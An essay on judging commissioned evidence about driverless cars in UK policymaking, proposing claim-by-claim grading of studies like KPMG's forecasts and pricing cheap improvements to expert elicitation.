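Parliament had heard mostly from supporters of autonomous vehicles before either CCAV forecast appeared. In late 2016, a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into the government's policy on the technology. Tennant, Howard and Stares (2021) analysed the text of the inquiry in *Building the UK vision of a driverless future* and found that people and organisations committed to the technology dominated it, while sceptical views were rare. Evidence to inquiries comes mostly from those with the time and motive to submit it, and trade bodies usually have more of both than pedestrians.

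Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have studied the same problem in policy reports. Their *Steering the Future* (*Policy and Society*, 2025) examines the expert knowledge and stakeholder voices in reports about autonomous vehicles. A conference paper from the same university, *Tracking academic contributions to policymaking for autonomous vehicles* (2022), distinguishes two ways of using knowledge to make policy, relying on experts and "convening" interested parties. In a preliminary analysis, academic knowledge had more influence in the expert approach, though policymakers who convened people also used it.

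KPMG's study mixed the two approaches. It interviewed academics as well as carmakers, but the trade body that convened the work chose the question, and the result reached the public as independent expert evidence. Readers who know that a document comes from a meeting of interested parties can use it as a statement of what those parties want.

### Grading one claim at a time

Health researchers use a method called GRADE-CERQual to decide how much confidence to place in findings from reviews that combine many interview studies and similar research. They grade each finding separately, starting from high confidence. They lower the grade if the studies had serious flaws in method, if the finding fits the underlying data poorly, if the data are thin, or if the studies took place in settings unlike the one that matters. The final grade is high, moderate, low or very low.

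Commissioned studies also need grading claim by claim, because a single report can contain a sound list of problems and a worthless forecast date. The checks have to differ a little from those used in health, where reviewers rarely deal with forecasts or with a sponsor who wrote the assumptions.

| Check | What to find out | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and control | Who paid, who wrote the assumptions, and who commented on drafts | Market sizes |
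| Selection | How the researcher found the experts, who declined, and who has ties to the sponsor | Lists of issues, dates |
| Number and independence | How many people took part, and whether they share data, employers or interests | Dates, claims about "most experts" |
| Questions | Whether the report includes the question guide, and whether any prompts lean one way | Lists of issues |
| Numbers and dates | Whether there is a range, a probability, a deadline and a clear definition | Dates, market sizes |
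| Dissent | Whether the summary shows who disagreed and why | All claims |
| Track record | How earlier forecasts by the same people or method turned out | Dates, market sizes |
| Fit | Whether this method could ever support this kind of claim | All claims |

The reader should begin by writing the claim as one sentence, with its place and date, and then check whether the method can support it. If it cannot, as when a claim about what "most experts expect" rests on ten interviews, the grade is very low regardless of the other answers. Otherwise the grade starts at high and drops one level for each serious failure that bears on the claim. If someone has checked the claim independently, the result of that check should replace the grade.

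William Sutherland and Mark Burgman's rules for using experts, published in *Nature* in 2015, help with several of these checks. Sutherland and Burgman advise policymakers to consult diverse groups of people working well within their own fields, and not to let famous or forceful experts overawe them. They also advise testing experts, so a distinguished panel with no scored forecasts should get no credit for its track record.

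In the University of Cambridge account of their article, Sutherland shows that a plain question can have several meanings, which is especially useful to know when reading reports by trade bodies. Experts asked how many diseased animals there are in an area may or may not count those that have recovered. "What will driverless cars be worth to Britain?" is ambiguous in the same way. The answer was £41.7 billion for sales, but £2.7 billion for the direct value added by British makers of the technology.

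Burgman argues that officials should decide whether they want facts, predictions or advice. He says advice assumes that the expert shares the decision-maker's values and objectives. The techUK evidence contained a forecast, a description of trials and a request for money. A committee could accept the description, discount the forecast and not count the request as evidence.

### Three claims graded

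KPMG's list of issues deserves the highest grade. In 2015 KPMG told regulators to attend to liability, privacy, cyber security, telecommunications standards and testing, and later laws and official reports have confirmed that most of these problems existed. KPMG was less good at judging how much work was needed. It thought existing law on manufacturers' defects was largely sufficient for deciding liability after a crash.

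The same list gets a low grade as evidence that KPMG found all the main issues. KPMG relied heavily on industry interviewees and did not publish its questions, which lowers the grade by two levels. The list omits wheelchair access and taxi drivers' livelihoods, both of which came up when the London Assembly heard from a wider group.

The date gets a much lower grade. "Fully autonomous technology will become available after 2025" came from carmakers who followed the same technology and shared an interest in it, and they gave no probability or latest date. Taking off one level each for selection, independence and the missing numbers leaves a very low grade. The phrase has at least two meanings. If it includes driverless taxis in mapped areas, the carmakers were too pessimistic, because Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020. If it means a private car that can drive itself anywhere, nobody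 sells one yet, and "after 2025" can never be proved wrong. KPMG did note that a few companies, such as Google, disagreed and were already working on full autonomy, and those companies were right about taxis.

The forecast that Britons will spend £41.7 billion on vehicles of Level 3 or above in 2035 gets a very low grade. The sponsor wrote the uptake scenarios, the previous edition's figure for 2025 was more than ten times too high by the consultants' own later estimate, and the low and high scenarios differ by a factor of five. The report is open about its method, which makes these faults easy to find but doesn't make the forecast more likely to come true.

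A conditional version deserves a higher grade: "If 40% of new cars in 2035 have Level 3 automation or higher, Britons will spend about £42 billion on such vehicles." This is mostly arithmetic that a reader can check. But it also depends on total sales of 3.2 million cars a year, and if sales stay near 2 million, the same 40% gives about £27 billion. A moderate grade seems fair. The conditional version would have made a less striking headline, but officials could safely have used it in 2021 if they had stated the condition each time.

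Other readers might grade some claims a level lower, particularly if they give more weight to a sponsor's involvement. Two people who graded the same claim separately and then compared notes would catch most careless judgments, but they would probably still disagree about borderline cases.

### When officials cannot wait

Officials often object that they have to decide now, and that a flawed study is better than none. They are right that waiting has drawbacks. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles took years to prepare, and a ministry that had waited for reliable sales forecasts would not have started.

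But many decisions do not depend on the doubtful figure. Burgman notes in *Tips to get the best out of experts* that decision-makers may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about maximising expected benefit. An official can ask whether she would decide differently if the figure were £16 billion rather than £82 billion. Rules on who pays after a crash are worth writing in either case. Rebuilding roads for driverless cars would make sense only if the cars became very common, and perhaps not even then. KPMG had allowed for higher spending on infrastructure, but seven years later techUK told Parliament that developers design their vehicles to use roads as they are, so a minister who had put off that spending would have lost nothing.

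When the figure matters, better evidence need not take long or cost much. The estimates below are rough and are based on a study of ten interviews by a consultant who charges £1,000 a day. A large firm might charge twice that.

| Improvement | Extra work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the experts' ties to the sponsor and how many people declined | Half a day | £500 |
| Publish the question guide | An hour | Under £200 |
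| Collect three dated forecasts from each expert by email and publish them | Two days | £2,000 |
| Interview five more people who are likely to disagree | Three days | £3,000 |
| Have a second analyst sort the transcripts independently | Two days | £2,000 |
| Ask an AI forecasting system the same dated questions | An hour | Under £200 |

All six improvements together would cost less than £8,000 and add perhaps two weeks. By comparison, the government had invested £200 million in research on connected and autonomous vehicles by January 2021. If there is money for only one improvement, the five extra interviews are probably the best choice for a list of issues, and the dated forecasts for anything about timing. Publishing the question guide costs almost nothing, so officials have reason to lower the grade if a sponsor refuses to do it.

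A forecast built on a model needs different changes. Someone other than the sponsor should write the scenario for how fast people will buy the product, which might take a specialist a week. It takes little extra work to print the low and high figures beside the central one and to show what the previous edition predicted for the current year. Maclean's press release could have included both the range and the earlier prediction.
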